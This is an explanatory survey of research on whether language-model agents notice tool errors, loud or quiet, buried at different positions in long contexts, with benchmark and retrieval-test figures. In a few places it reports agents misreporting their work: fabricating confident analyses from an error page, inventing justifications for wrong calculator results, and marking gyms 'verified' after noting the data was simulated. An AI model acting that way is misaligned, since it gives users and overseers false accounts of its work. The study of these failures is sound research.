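# Position of Error Signals in Long Contexts and Whether Language-Model Agents Notice Them

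## Error signals, the context window and three meanings of "position"

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by letting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose one action after another. The program performs each action, such as searching a folder, editing a file or booking a flight, and the model reads the result before choosing the next. The result is sometimes an error message, or it looks normal but is wrong. In a long task, the model may have to act on an error that arrived tens of thousands of words earlier in its record of the work. The error's position in that record could affect whether the agent notices it and whether it repairs the damage.

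### How an error reaches the model

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. The context window is the text, counted in tokens, that a model can read when it produces its next output. Apart from this text, the model has only what it learned in training. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the window's maximum size as one million tokens for the company's current models. Everything counts towards that limit, including the instructions, the user's messages, all tool results, and the output that the model is writing.

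A model on its own only produces text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls and decides what text enters the model's context. People use these terms loosely, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) starts from the confusion between "harness" and "scaffold". A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with particular inputs. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model requests get_weather for San Francisco, in Celsius. The harness runs the function and returns a tool result that contains the text "15 degrees".

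*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these pieces work together in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, and the model responds with either an answer or a tool call. The harness executes any call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model responds without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls. Each new prompt begins with the old one, word for word, so OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation. An error message therefore keeps its place in the prompt as new text is added after it, at least until the harness replaces a record that has become too long with a shorter version.

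Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) write in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a tool failure reaches the model only as text inside the history. They use the term "decision step" for the first request to the model that contains the failed result, because the model chooses its response there. Different failures arrive in the same form, as tool results, but need different responses. If a service is temporarily unavailable (HTTP code 503), the same call may work on a second try. If an edit failed because the agent left a required field empty, the agent has to change the call. If a service refuses access for lack of a credential (HTTP code 403), repeating the call won't help and the agent should tell the user.

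Some errors never enter the context, so they have no position in it and the agent cannot fairly be blamed for missing them. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, distinguishes failures that the host program handles by itself, where "the model never sees it", from failures that the model should read.

### Loud faults and quiet faults

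A loud fault is one the tool reports as an error. In Anthropic's weather example, the tool returns "ConnectionError: the weather service API is not available (HTTP 500)" with a flag that marks the result as an error. In a quiet fault, the tool returns a well-formed but wrong result with no error message. Suppose the weather service replied "21 degrees" on a day when the temperature was 15. The agent could catch the mistake only by comparing the reply with other information it has.

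The terms "loud" and "quiet" come from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, in which Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke the tools of six models as they worked through 24 multi-step tasks. Three of the faults were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The quiet fault let the call succeed but altered the result, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between "signalled" and "unsignalled" failures, but its unsignalled class also includes empty, redacted and truncated results that carry a success status.

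*Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a borderline case from a production system, in which an agent received a cached error page as if it were ordinary content and turned it into a confident, fabricated analysis. The error text was in the context, but the fault still counts as quiet because the tool delivered the page as a success. In the same system, a person reading the output was the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

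A loud fault puts its error signal, meaning anything in the context that shows something has gone wrong, in one identifiable place. With a quiet fault, the mistake and its signal can have different positions, because the evidence against the wrong value may be somewhere else in the context or may not have arrived yet. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs by agents that operate desktop computers. The median gap between the step that caused the failure and the first explicit evidence of it was 17 steps.

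### Noticing, changing course and recovering

Kraishan scored three things separately because an agent can mention an error without acting on it, or reach a correct result by chance without noticing that anything was wrong.

A second language model scored noticing by reading one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, and judging whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told whether a fault was present. Kraishan acknowledges that this method misses agents that notice a problem but do not mention it. A fuller definition would also count agents that act on a problem without mentioning it, for example by querying a second source.

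An agent changed course if its first action after the fault used a different tool or different inputs from the failed action. Whether an agent changed course is a poor measure of how well it responded, because repeating the identical call may be the best move after a brief outage.

Recovery meant that the files, accounts and other records in the test environment ended in the same state that the same model had reached on a separate run without a fault. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the 60.4% recovery rate after quiet faults was only slightly below that baseline. However, this measure misses errors that don't change any records. If the agent reads a wrong temperature and passes it on to the user, no file changes and the run counts as a recovery, although the user now has a false answer. A transcript can also report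 a success that the records don't show. Engineers at Anthropic give the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight at the end of its transcript, when what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

In practice, these measures can give different results. Kraishan compared "reasoning" models, which deliberate at length before they answer, with their standard counterparts. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about equally often. Wang and colleagues, who had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, report 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged evidence against an error and continued unchanged. In one, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms observed that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A study that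 records only whether the task succeeded would miss these differences. It could also miss an effect of position on noticing if the success rate stayed the same.

### Task step, context depth and distance

An error in an agent's run can be "early" or "late" in at least three senses. Task step is where in the sequence of actions the fault occurs. Context depth is the share of the context's tokens that come before the error signal, from 0% at the start to 100% at the end. Distance is the number of tokens between the error signal and the point where the model must act on it.

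Suppose each step an agent takes adds 1,000 tokens to the record. An error that arrives at the end of step 10 has 10,000 tokens before it. If the agent needs to use the error at the end of step 40, the record holds 40,000 tokens, so the error's depth is 25% and its distance is 30,000 tokens.

If one of the tool results after the error includes an irrelevant 100,000-token server log, the record grows to 140,000 tokens, the error's depth falls to about 7%, and its distance rises to 130,000 tokens. If the same log comes before the error instead, the record is the same length, but the depth is about 79% and the distance is 30,000 tokens again. The agent has taken the same forty actions in all three cases.

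| Context | Task step of the error | Tokens before the error | Distance | Context depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 10 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 25% |
| Log after the error | 10 | 10,000 | 130,000 | about 7% |
| Log before the error | 10 | 110,000 | 30,000 | about 79% |

An error message's depth also falls as the context grows, even though the message stays at the same token position. When the error arrives, it is the last thing in the context, at a depth of 100%. Its depth is 50% by step 20 and 25% by step 40.

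If *b* is the number of tokens before the error and *a* is the number after it, ignoring the length of the message itself, then the distance is *a*, the total length is *a* + *b*, and the depth is *b* / (*a* + *b*). Any two of these determine the third. Moving an error towards the start of a context of fixed length lowers its depth and raises its distance, while adding padding (text that changes lengths and positions without changing the task) also changes the total length. No experiment can change depth alone, so a claim about depth always needs a check against distance or length.

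### Why ordinary runs mix them up

Experiments can separate these quantities by inserting irrelevant logs, but in ordinary use they usually vary together. An error from an early step is usually also far back in the context, at a low depth, and has had more time to spread into later work. Suppose an agent reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet at step 10 and by step 40 has built a budget, a chart and an email on those figures. If it fails to correct the mistake, the original signal may be too far back for the model to use well, or the model may use the signal well but have thirty steps of work to undo.

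Errors that ruin a run tend to come early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7. Around step 12, the typical run passed the point after which no recovery was observed, and the first outward sign of trouble came around step 16. Wang and colleagues annotated 95 runs across two datasets. In the larger dataset, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the resulting false belief or bad data and used it again.

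This overlap can make a result look like a position effect when it may have another cause. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a system that reads the log of a failed coding run and tries to identify the step where the run went wrong. It picked the right step in only 19% to 26% of cases when the error fell in the first fifth of the run, against 54% to 57% when it fell in the middle stretch. The paper attributes this gap to how early errors develop, not to where the text sits in the context. Early errors are often hidden in a plan that only later produces visibly bad code, or their effects build up silently. When the system chose the wrong step, it chose one that was too late 81% of the time. The paper's explanation is persuasive, but the data cannot rule out that position also contributes.

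Benchmarks can have the same overlap. *ParaRecover* (2026) tests agents that run several tools in parallel. Its easier level contains errors from the previous round, and its harder level contains errors that have spread over several rounds or combined with new ones. A lower score on the harder level could reflect the age, spread or number of the errors.

Hu and colleagues came closer to isolating delay. They cut failed runs at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps after the root cause and had an agent continue from each point with no warning that anything was wrong. They call this number of steps "takeover depth", which is unrelated to context depth. Within one failed run, the error stays at the same task step, but each later cut adds distance from it, wrong entries in files and visible symptoms on the screen. The agents keep only the last 20 screenshots, so at 25 steps the image of the original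 mistake is no longer in the context. The set of failures also shrinks, from 602 at the first cut to 231 at the last, because a later cut includes only runs that last long enough and whose error has not become explicit before then.

When the cut moved from 20 to 25 steps, the rate at which OpenAI's GPT 5.5 recognised a problem in the earlier work rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but the share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that symptoms accumulate while the evidence needed to diagnose them drops out of view. They may well be right, but so many things changed at once that we can't tell from these figures how much of the decline is due to position.

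The problem can remain even when faults are introduced deliberately. In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts and corrupted values occurred at a median of step 2, while missing tools and renamed parameters occurred at step 5, because those two could occur only once the agent called a particular tool. Comparing kinds of fault therefore partly means comparing steps, so Kraishan treats timeouts versus corrupted values as the cleanest contrast.

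The open question is what changes when only the error signal's position in the context changes. A test would have to keep the task, the fault, the step where it occurs and the work that depends on it the same, and use unrelated text to change the position. There is reason to expect some effect, since models often use material at the start and end of a long text better than material in the middle. The size of the effect matters to anyone who builds a harness. If distance causes most of the harm, repeating an old error message near the end of the context might be a simple fix. If the harm comes from the error spreading into later work, the agent would still have a budget, a chart and an email to correct after seeing the repeated message.

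## What agents notice when the error has just arrived

Agents can miss an error even when it is at the very end of their context, so an error's position doesn't explain every miss. Any harm from position has to be measured as a drop from the rate at which agents notice errors that have just arrived. That rate is already low for quiet faults.

### Loud and quiet faults in the same tasks

Kraishan's experiment gives the most direct measurement. Its 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents work in simulated environments such as file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings. In each task, a user makes several requests in turn, typically five. Six models attempted every task twice under each of five conditions (the four faults and a fault-free run), and two of them repeated the whole set with an extra line in the prompt, for 1,920 trials in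 all. A fault occurred at most once per trial. In 226 trials the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool, and Kraishan excluded those trials.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the fault-free state |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Altered value (quiet) | 58.8% | 60.4% |
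| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents reacted to the loud faults in 91.3% of trials. The three noticing rates are within a percentage point of each other, even though a timeout calls for a retry, a missing tool for a new plan and a renamed parameter for a corrected call. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay much less attention to the content a tool returns. The figure for quiet faults is imprecise because there were only 24 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

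The 26.8% in the last row is a baseline for the other rows. The judge also scored one tool call from the middle of each fault-free run, and in 26.8% of the cases where that call had succeeded, it labeled the agent as having treated the result as a problem. Some of these will be reasonable remarks about an unexpected but correct result, and some will be the judge's mistakes (its scores matched a human coder's on 85.9% of the trials that both scored). Whatever the cause, a quiet fault that had no effect on the agent would still have produced a "noticing" rate of about 27%.

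Subtracting the fault-free rate of 26.8% leaves 64.5 points for loud faults and 32.0 for quiet ones. Agents appear to notice quiet faults about two-thirds as often as loud ones in the raw figures, but only half as often after the subtraction. If background reports occur independently of the fault, the quiet fault prompted a reaction in (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the trials that would otherwise have had none. The same calculation gives 88% for loud faults.

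The fault-free rate is an imperfect baseline because it comes from the middle of a run, and most faults occurred earlier. Genuine errors in some fault-free runs, such as a failed login, provide a check on the rate for loud faults. Kraishan kept these errors out of the baseline. Agents acknowledged 90% of them, almost the same as for the injected errors.

### Noticing did little for recovery

The baseline for recovery is the agreement between fault-free runs. It was 63.3% overall but varied widely by model, from 84.4% for the standard Claude model to 41.7% for three others. Only the missing tool clearly pushed recovery below this baseline.

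Among trials with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. That ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also controlled for the model. Across all kinds of fault combined, agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they did not. The combined figures are misleading because agents rarely noticed the altered value but often counted as having "recovered" from it, since no records changed.

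The deficit in noticing among reasoning models comes mostly from the Qwen family. Qwen's reasoning model noticed errors 16.6 points less often than its standard counterpart, compared with 6.2 points for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek gap could be chance, and the Claude gap disappears under a different statistical model. Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model think of another action more than it helps it check a value. The scoring could also explain the results. If the judge saw only the agent's visible reply, a model that worked out the problem in its private deliberation and silently changed course would be scored as changing course without noticing the error, which matches the pattern in the data.

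### The same gap in other experiments

In Kraishan's runs, each agent reached the fault through its own sequence of steps. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed that variation by giving every model the same recorded history up to each of 167 points in e-commerce workflows. Each history ended with the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure. The agent then continued freely for up to 25 steps and could query the original tool again, which would usually return the right answer.

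Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72% to 83% of tasks after the correct value, 51% to 56% after the open failure and 28% to 40% after the wrong value. They noticed 47% to 59% of the open failures but only 21% to 34% of the wrong values. These rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because the definition of noticing is stricter, requiring the agent both to identify the anomaly and to act on it. The main results give no noticing rate for histories that ended in the correct value, so the rates can't be corrected for false alarms. Still, every model noticed open failures more often than wrong values, and these models are much stronger than Kraishan's.

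*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Faults are explicit (loud) or implicit (quiet), and either kind can be transient, affecting only the first call to the tool, or permanent. A retry fixes a transient fault, but a permanent one requires using another tool or, if none exists, stopping and reporting the failure. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four models, out of the nine tested, completed with a prompt that did not mention faults.

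| Model | No fault | Loud, first call | Loud, every call | Quiet, first call | Quiet, every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 60 | 33 | 8 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 68 | 35 | 12 | 10 |

Zhu and colleagues instructed the model that wrote these quiet faults to make each one detectable by common sense, without outside checking, so the results include negative prices and a count of ten items beside an empty list. Repeating the call would have fixed the transient faults. Completion rates still fell to between 6% and 12%.

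That number measures something different from the 60.4% recovery in Kraishan's experiment, though it looks far worse. ToolMaze alters fields that later tools need, so an uncorrected value spoils the rest of the task, whereas many of Kraishan's altered values were only read and never written anywhere. ToolMaze also does not score noticing separately, so some agents that failed to complete the task may have noticed the problem and carried on.

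Part of the damage may come from the harness. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, ToolMaze's harness ran only the first but stored all of them in the model's history. The model then treated the skipped calls as if they had run.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) put the fault in the request instead of the reply. For example, when the agent asks for the weather in London, the harness changes the city to Manchester before running the call, so the agent gets a genuine, well-formed reply about the wrong city. Gurram compared the outcomes of 1,085 pairs of runs across seven models. Both runs in a pair used the same model and task, but one had its first tool call altered in this way.

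The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% overall, and from 26.3% to 71.0% in runs where the altered call executed without an error. In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct input. The request came directly before the reply, so when the reply named the city or the date, the contradictory details were almost next to each other. The models are old (including GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini), and newer ones may do better.

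Gurram's paper also shows that measures of noticing can mislead. An earlier version reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash "rejected" 95% of corrupted inputs, but Gurram withdrew the measure because the model had executed almost no tools and so had hardly anything to reject. The main result also depended heavily on the scoring method. When a panel of three language models judged the same 1,085 pairs against loose descriptions of the task, the increase in wrong answers was 2.5 points instead of 22.0.

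### Does it help to ask for a check?

Research on this question started with single tool results. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator. For a problem whose answer was 25, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it, and could score far worse than they did without a calculator. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

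Sun and colleagues then gave the models 300 wrong outputs and 300 correct ones, and asked them only to accept or reject each. GPT-4 judged at least 91% correctly under every prompt. The smaller models, once warned, started rejecting correct outputs too. If the test had included only wrong outputs, this greater tendency to reject would have looked like better detection.

Kraishan added a line to the prompt telling the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Noticing rose by only 0.6 points in the standard Claude model and 2.5 points in the reasoning version, both within chance, and the overall rate for quiet faults fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan's explanation is that Sun's models judged one output on request, whereas an agent has to catch the anomaly while carrying out a plan.

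A warning did help some agents in ToolMaze, however. The prompt said tools might return bad data, described what to look for and allowed the agent to stop. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate under transient quiet faults rose from 7% to 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%. MiniMax M2.7 did not improve. The ToolMaze prompt was more specific than Kraishan's, its faults were more obvious and the models that gained most were stronger, and any of these could account for the difference. Even there, warnings have limits. In *Outcome Monitors*, four models with a standing warning about faults completed only 10.9% of the harder quiet-fault tasks when the harness added no notice to the faulty result.

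Zhang and colleagues went further than adding a line to the prompt by adding a step in which the agent considered whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. All three models tested noticed more faults and queried the original tool more often, but task completion rose only slightly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

### What fresh errors imply about buried ones

Kraishan's results provide little evidence about whether agents notice errors deep in a long context. The faults came early, with 42.1% in the first two steps and half by the third, and no run went beyond 15 tool calls. The judge looked only at what the agent wrote next, so the results don't show whether the same agents would still act on a timeout message thirty steps later.

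Zhang and colleagues come a little closer to testing the effect of position, because their wrong values entered at different stages of the workflow. The wrong value was always at the end of the history when the agent took over, but the amount of text before it varied. Agents noticed 26.4% of early faults, 17.5% of middle ones, and a still smaller share of late ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a shorter history makes a wrong value easier to spot. This is plausible, but later faults also involved different values and different stages of the work, and only 13 of the 167 points were late. Task completion rose from 30.9% for early faults to 39.5% for late ones, presumably because less work remained for a late error to affect.

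Being buried under later text should also affect loud and quiet faults differently. A timeout message contains words such as "error" and "timed out", which stay in the record. An agent that needs the message later has to find only that passage, and can recognise it without checking anything else.

A quiet fault has no such label. The evidence against it is sometimes in the result itself, as with the negative price, so the error and the evidence stay together as the context grows. The evidence may also be something the model learned in training, as when a result puts Beijing in the wrong time zone. Zhang and colleagues left out stale values because nothing the agent could see would show that they were out of date.

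Position is most interesting when a value looks wrong only in comparison with another passage. In one of Zhang's examples, a tool reports that a user is interested in "blockchain", which is odd only if the agent connects it with the user's history of watching local football. Agents noticed about 10% to 12% of such category errors, compared with 34% of altered numbers.

Suppose an agent reads at step 10 that it is 15 degrees in San Francisco, and at step 40 another tool returns 21 degrees for the same hour. At 1,000 tokens per step, the new result is near the end of the context, but the reading that contradicts it is 30,000 tokens back. That distance can make a quiet fault hard to notice even when it has just arrived. Later, both passages are far back, and the agent has to use both of them, with nothing in either to prompt the comparison. If a model used any one distant passage well 80% of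 the time, and the two uses were independent, it would use both well only 64% of the time.

This suggests that burying an error in a long context should lower the detection rate more for quiet faults than for loud ones. This is a hypothesis, since none of these agent experiments varied only the position of the contradicting passage. It could also fail in practice, because agents miss so many quiet faults that have just arrived that the detection rate may have little room to fall.

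Some tests outside agent work have relevant designs. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) includes a collection of 700 memos, 15 of which contain a conflicting claim that can't be detected from that memo alone. For example, one memo says who teaches a course, a second gives that teacher's hours, and a third contradicts them only when they are combined. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, inserted contradictory documents into a set either near each other or far apart, which is the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. The models they tested were usually right when they reported a contradiction but missed many, even though they had been told to look for one, unlike an agent in the middle of booking a flight.

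## How well models use information at different positions in a long context

Much of the expectation that position matters comes from question-answering experiments, in which a researcher can move one passage around a long text and leave everything else unchanged. The experiments in *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave the best-known position effect its name. Current models do far better on tests of this kind. It is less clear how much that helps an agent notice an old error, because agents, unlike models in these tests, usually aren't asked about the text they need to notice.

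### The U-shaped curve of 2023

In the main experiment, a model received a question that someone had typed into Google, along with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The rest were the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant, so they were usually on topic. Liu and colleagues moved the answer by reordering the passages and lengthened the context by adding more that lacked the answer. The table shows the share of 2,655 questions that each of three models answered correctly with 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens in all.

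| Place of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| No passages | 56.1% | 48.3% | 35.0% |
| Only the right passage | 88.3% | 76.1% | 83.4% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve as the position of the answer changed. When the answer was in the tenth passage, the model did slightly worse than it did with no passages at all. Accuracy didn't simply fall with distance from the question, which came after the passages. The model was most accurate when the answer was in the first passage, the farthest from the question.

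The effect of length also depended on the answer's position. For the longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, going from 10 passages to 30 lowered the score by 3.5 points when the answer came first, by about 10 points when it was in the middle, and not at all when it came last.

Even in 2023, the effect of position on performance varied a lot between models. Claude-1.3 scored only about four points higher at its best position than at its worst, and LongChat did worst at the fifteenth position rather than the tenth. The smallest Llama 2 model did better when the information was at the end of the context, but not when it was at the start.

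In a second experiment, the prompt listed up to 300 pairs of random, meaningless identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, while the longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position with 300 pairs. When Liu and colleagues named the wanted identifier before the list as well as after it, the same model made no errors. Putting the question both before and after the passages in the Wikipedia task made little difference.

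Later work showed that the shape of the curve depends on length and training. *HELMET* (2024) placed the answer at six depths in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally favoured the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with an answer in the middle than with one at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained a small open model on questions whose answers depended on short segments of a long context, to teach it that any position might matter. This greatly reduced the model's drop in performance in the middle. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a later paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, produced the U-shaped curve in small models by training them on a mix of two kinds of recall task, although the largest model they tested stayed almost flawless.

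### Single facts in very long contexts

The usual test of long contexts is the "needle in a haystack", in which the tester inserts one sentence into a long text and asks the model about it. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, used the scripts of the television series *Friends* as the haystack for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. McKinnon, who works at Google, wrote 20 snippets of new dialogue, such as one in which Monica says that her favourite ice cream is honey lavender, and spaced them evenly throughout the scripts. The model had to answer 26 questions about them.

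It answered all 26 questions correctly at each of seven lengths, the longest of which filled 92% of a window of about one million tokens. Each snippet had only one or two questions, so the test could miss a small dip in accuracy at a particular depth. A dip as large as GPT-3.5-Turbo's would almost certainly have caused at least a few mistakes. But the questions were easy, because they closely followed the wording of the snippets and no snippet contradicted or resembled another.

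Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests 18 models on a needle-in-a-haystack task and makes it harder in several ways. It places needles at 11 positions in inputs of eight lengths, and position made no notable difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question had less in common with the needle. Chroma sells search technology for AI applications, so it has some commercial interest in showing that long inputs hurt performance, but it published its code.

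Those two results are compatible only if we distinguish the effect of context length from the effect of position. A model can become less accurate as its context grows, even if it uses information equally well at every position. In that case, another 100,000 tokens of logs might reduce an agent's chance of noticing an old error by a similar amount whether they come before the error or after it.

Chroma also ran a test that looks more like an agent's record. It gave models 306 questions about a user's past conversations, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family of models did better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to count the days between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, and it wrongly replied that the history didn't give the dates.

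### Scores of the 2026 models

Laboratories now mostly report harder tests than the single-needle test. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the fifth of eight. In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links in a large network of randomly named nodes, and the model has to follow the links outwards from one node (a breadth-first search) and list the nodes it reaches. Its F1 score, out of 100, penalises both missing and wrongly included nodes.

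The MRCR scores below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. The GraphWalks scores come from Agentpedia, a website that summarised Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

| Test | Model | Shorter contexts | Longer contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight similar requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000 to 1 million) |
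| MRCR v2, eight similar requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000 to 512,000) | 96.3% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

Progress has been very fast. The blog of CodingFleet, a software vendor, lists 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 74.0% for GPT-5.5 on the longer version of MRCR. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the best current scores may be higher.

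These scores are averages over all positions, but a high enough average limits how large a position effect can be. GPT-6 Astra's 100.0% rules out a position effect on that task at up to 512,000 tokens. Even if the target replies were evenly spread and every lost point came from the middle third of the context, an average of 96.3% would still mean a score of about 89% there. Under the same assumptions, GPT-5.6 Sol, which averages 73.8%, could score as low as 21% in the middle third. That is a lower bound, not an estimate, but it shows that an average of 73.8% reveals little about the effect of position.

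### Why the results differ

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the answer's position and McKinnon found that it didn't, partly because McKinnon tested newer models. The tests also differed, since Liu surrounded the answer with related passages and McKinnon's snippets had no similar text around them. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the related passages with random Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose and the older models still used information at some positions much better than at others.

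Shared wording makes retrieval much easier. The question "What is Monica's favourite ice cream flavor?" shares several words with a line in which she names it. Chroma contrasts this with an example from the benchmark NoLiMa, which asks which character has been to Helsinki when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki, because the question's wording doesn't help it find the sentence. An agent's search for errors will match a loud fault as directly as the ice cream question matches its answer, but many quiet faults are more like the Helsinki example.

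Similar passages cause a different kind of mistake, in which the model finds the right kind of information but the wrong instance. Chroma asked models for the best writing advice from a college classmate and added sentences to the context about advice from a professor, or advice that the writer no longer believed in. One such sentence was enough to lower accuracy, and the drop grew with the length of the input. Agents' records are full of near-duplicates like these. An agent that has called the same search tool 30 times may have five similar error messages in its context, four of which it has already dealt with. It has to work out which error is still unresolved, a task closer to MRCR than to retrieving a single distinct fact.

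Longer contexts reduce accuracy more when a model has to find several items. In *Needle Threading* (2024), models had to return up to 25 values at once, and several models fell below 20% accuracy as they approached their context limits. However, at least in the stronger models, context length reduced accuracy much more than the number of values did. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, whether the values were close together or scattered made no difference to accuracy.

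Combining the items seems to be harder than finding them. Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at one million tokens on an easier version of GraphWalks, which asks only which nodes link directly to a given node. The same model scored 79.4 when it had to follow links from node to node. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks prompt contains a larger network to search, so some of the decline on the harder version at greater lengths may have little to do with memory.

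All 18 models Chroma tested found needles more easily when the testers shuffled the haystack's sentences than when they left the essays intact. This is surprising, since one might expect an out-of-place sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma doesn't have an explanation. An orderly log may therefore not make an error easier for a model to notice.

### From answering questions to noticing errors

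Every retrieval test tells the model what to look for. An agent in the middle of a task rarely gets that help.

Suppose an agent has to find a day for a team workshop. At step 4 it reads the calendar of a colleague, Priya, and the tool returns her appointments up to 14 May, followed by the line "sync incomplete, later entries not loaded". At step 40, about 36,000 tokens later, the agent picks 20 May because Priya's calendar shows nothing on that day. If asked whether the calendar had loaded completely, a current model would very probably quote the warning. But the agent is looking for free days, and 20 May appears to be free, so nothing prompts it to check whether the calendar is complete. It could therefore schedule the workshop on a day when Priya is busy even if it could retrieve information perfectly from every position in the context.

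As a simplification, the chance of noticing an old error is the chance that the agent looks for a problem, multiplied by the chance that it finds the error once it looks:

P(notice) = P(look) × P(find | look)

A retrieval test asks the model for the old information directly. This sets the first factor, the chance that the model reconsiders old results, to 1, so the test measures only the second, the chance that it then retrieves the right information. If an agent reconsiders its old tool results on only 30% of the occasions when it should, its noticing rate is 30% even with perfect retrieval. The formula leaves out cases where an old warning influences the model without a deliberate check. Kraishan's agents failed to react to about four in ten altered values that had only just entered the context, so noticing can be low even when retrieval is hardly an issue.

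Position could still affect the first factor in a model where it no longer affects the second. When a warning has just arrived, the model is responding to it directly, so the warning alone can prompt a check. Thirty-six steps later, something else has to prompt the check, and in the workshop example nothing does. None of the retrieval scores measure whether position has this effect.

Liu's experiment with random identifiers suggests that models also retrieve information less reliably when the text comes before any indication of what to look for. The model did far better when the prompt gave the wanted identifier before the list. Similarly, when an agent reads Priya's calendar at step 4, nothing in its context yet shows that 20 May will matter. The comparison is imperfect, because the agent has already been given the task of scheduling a workshop, and because putting the question first barely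 helped on the Wikipedia questions.

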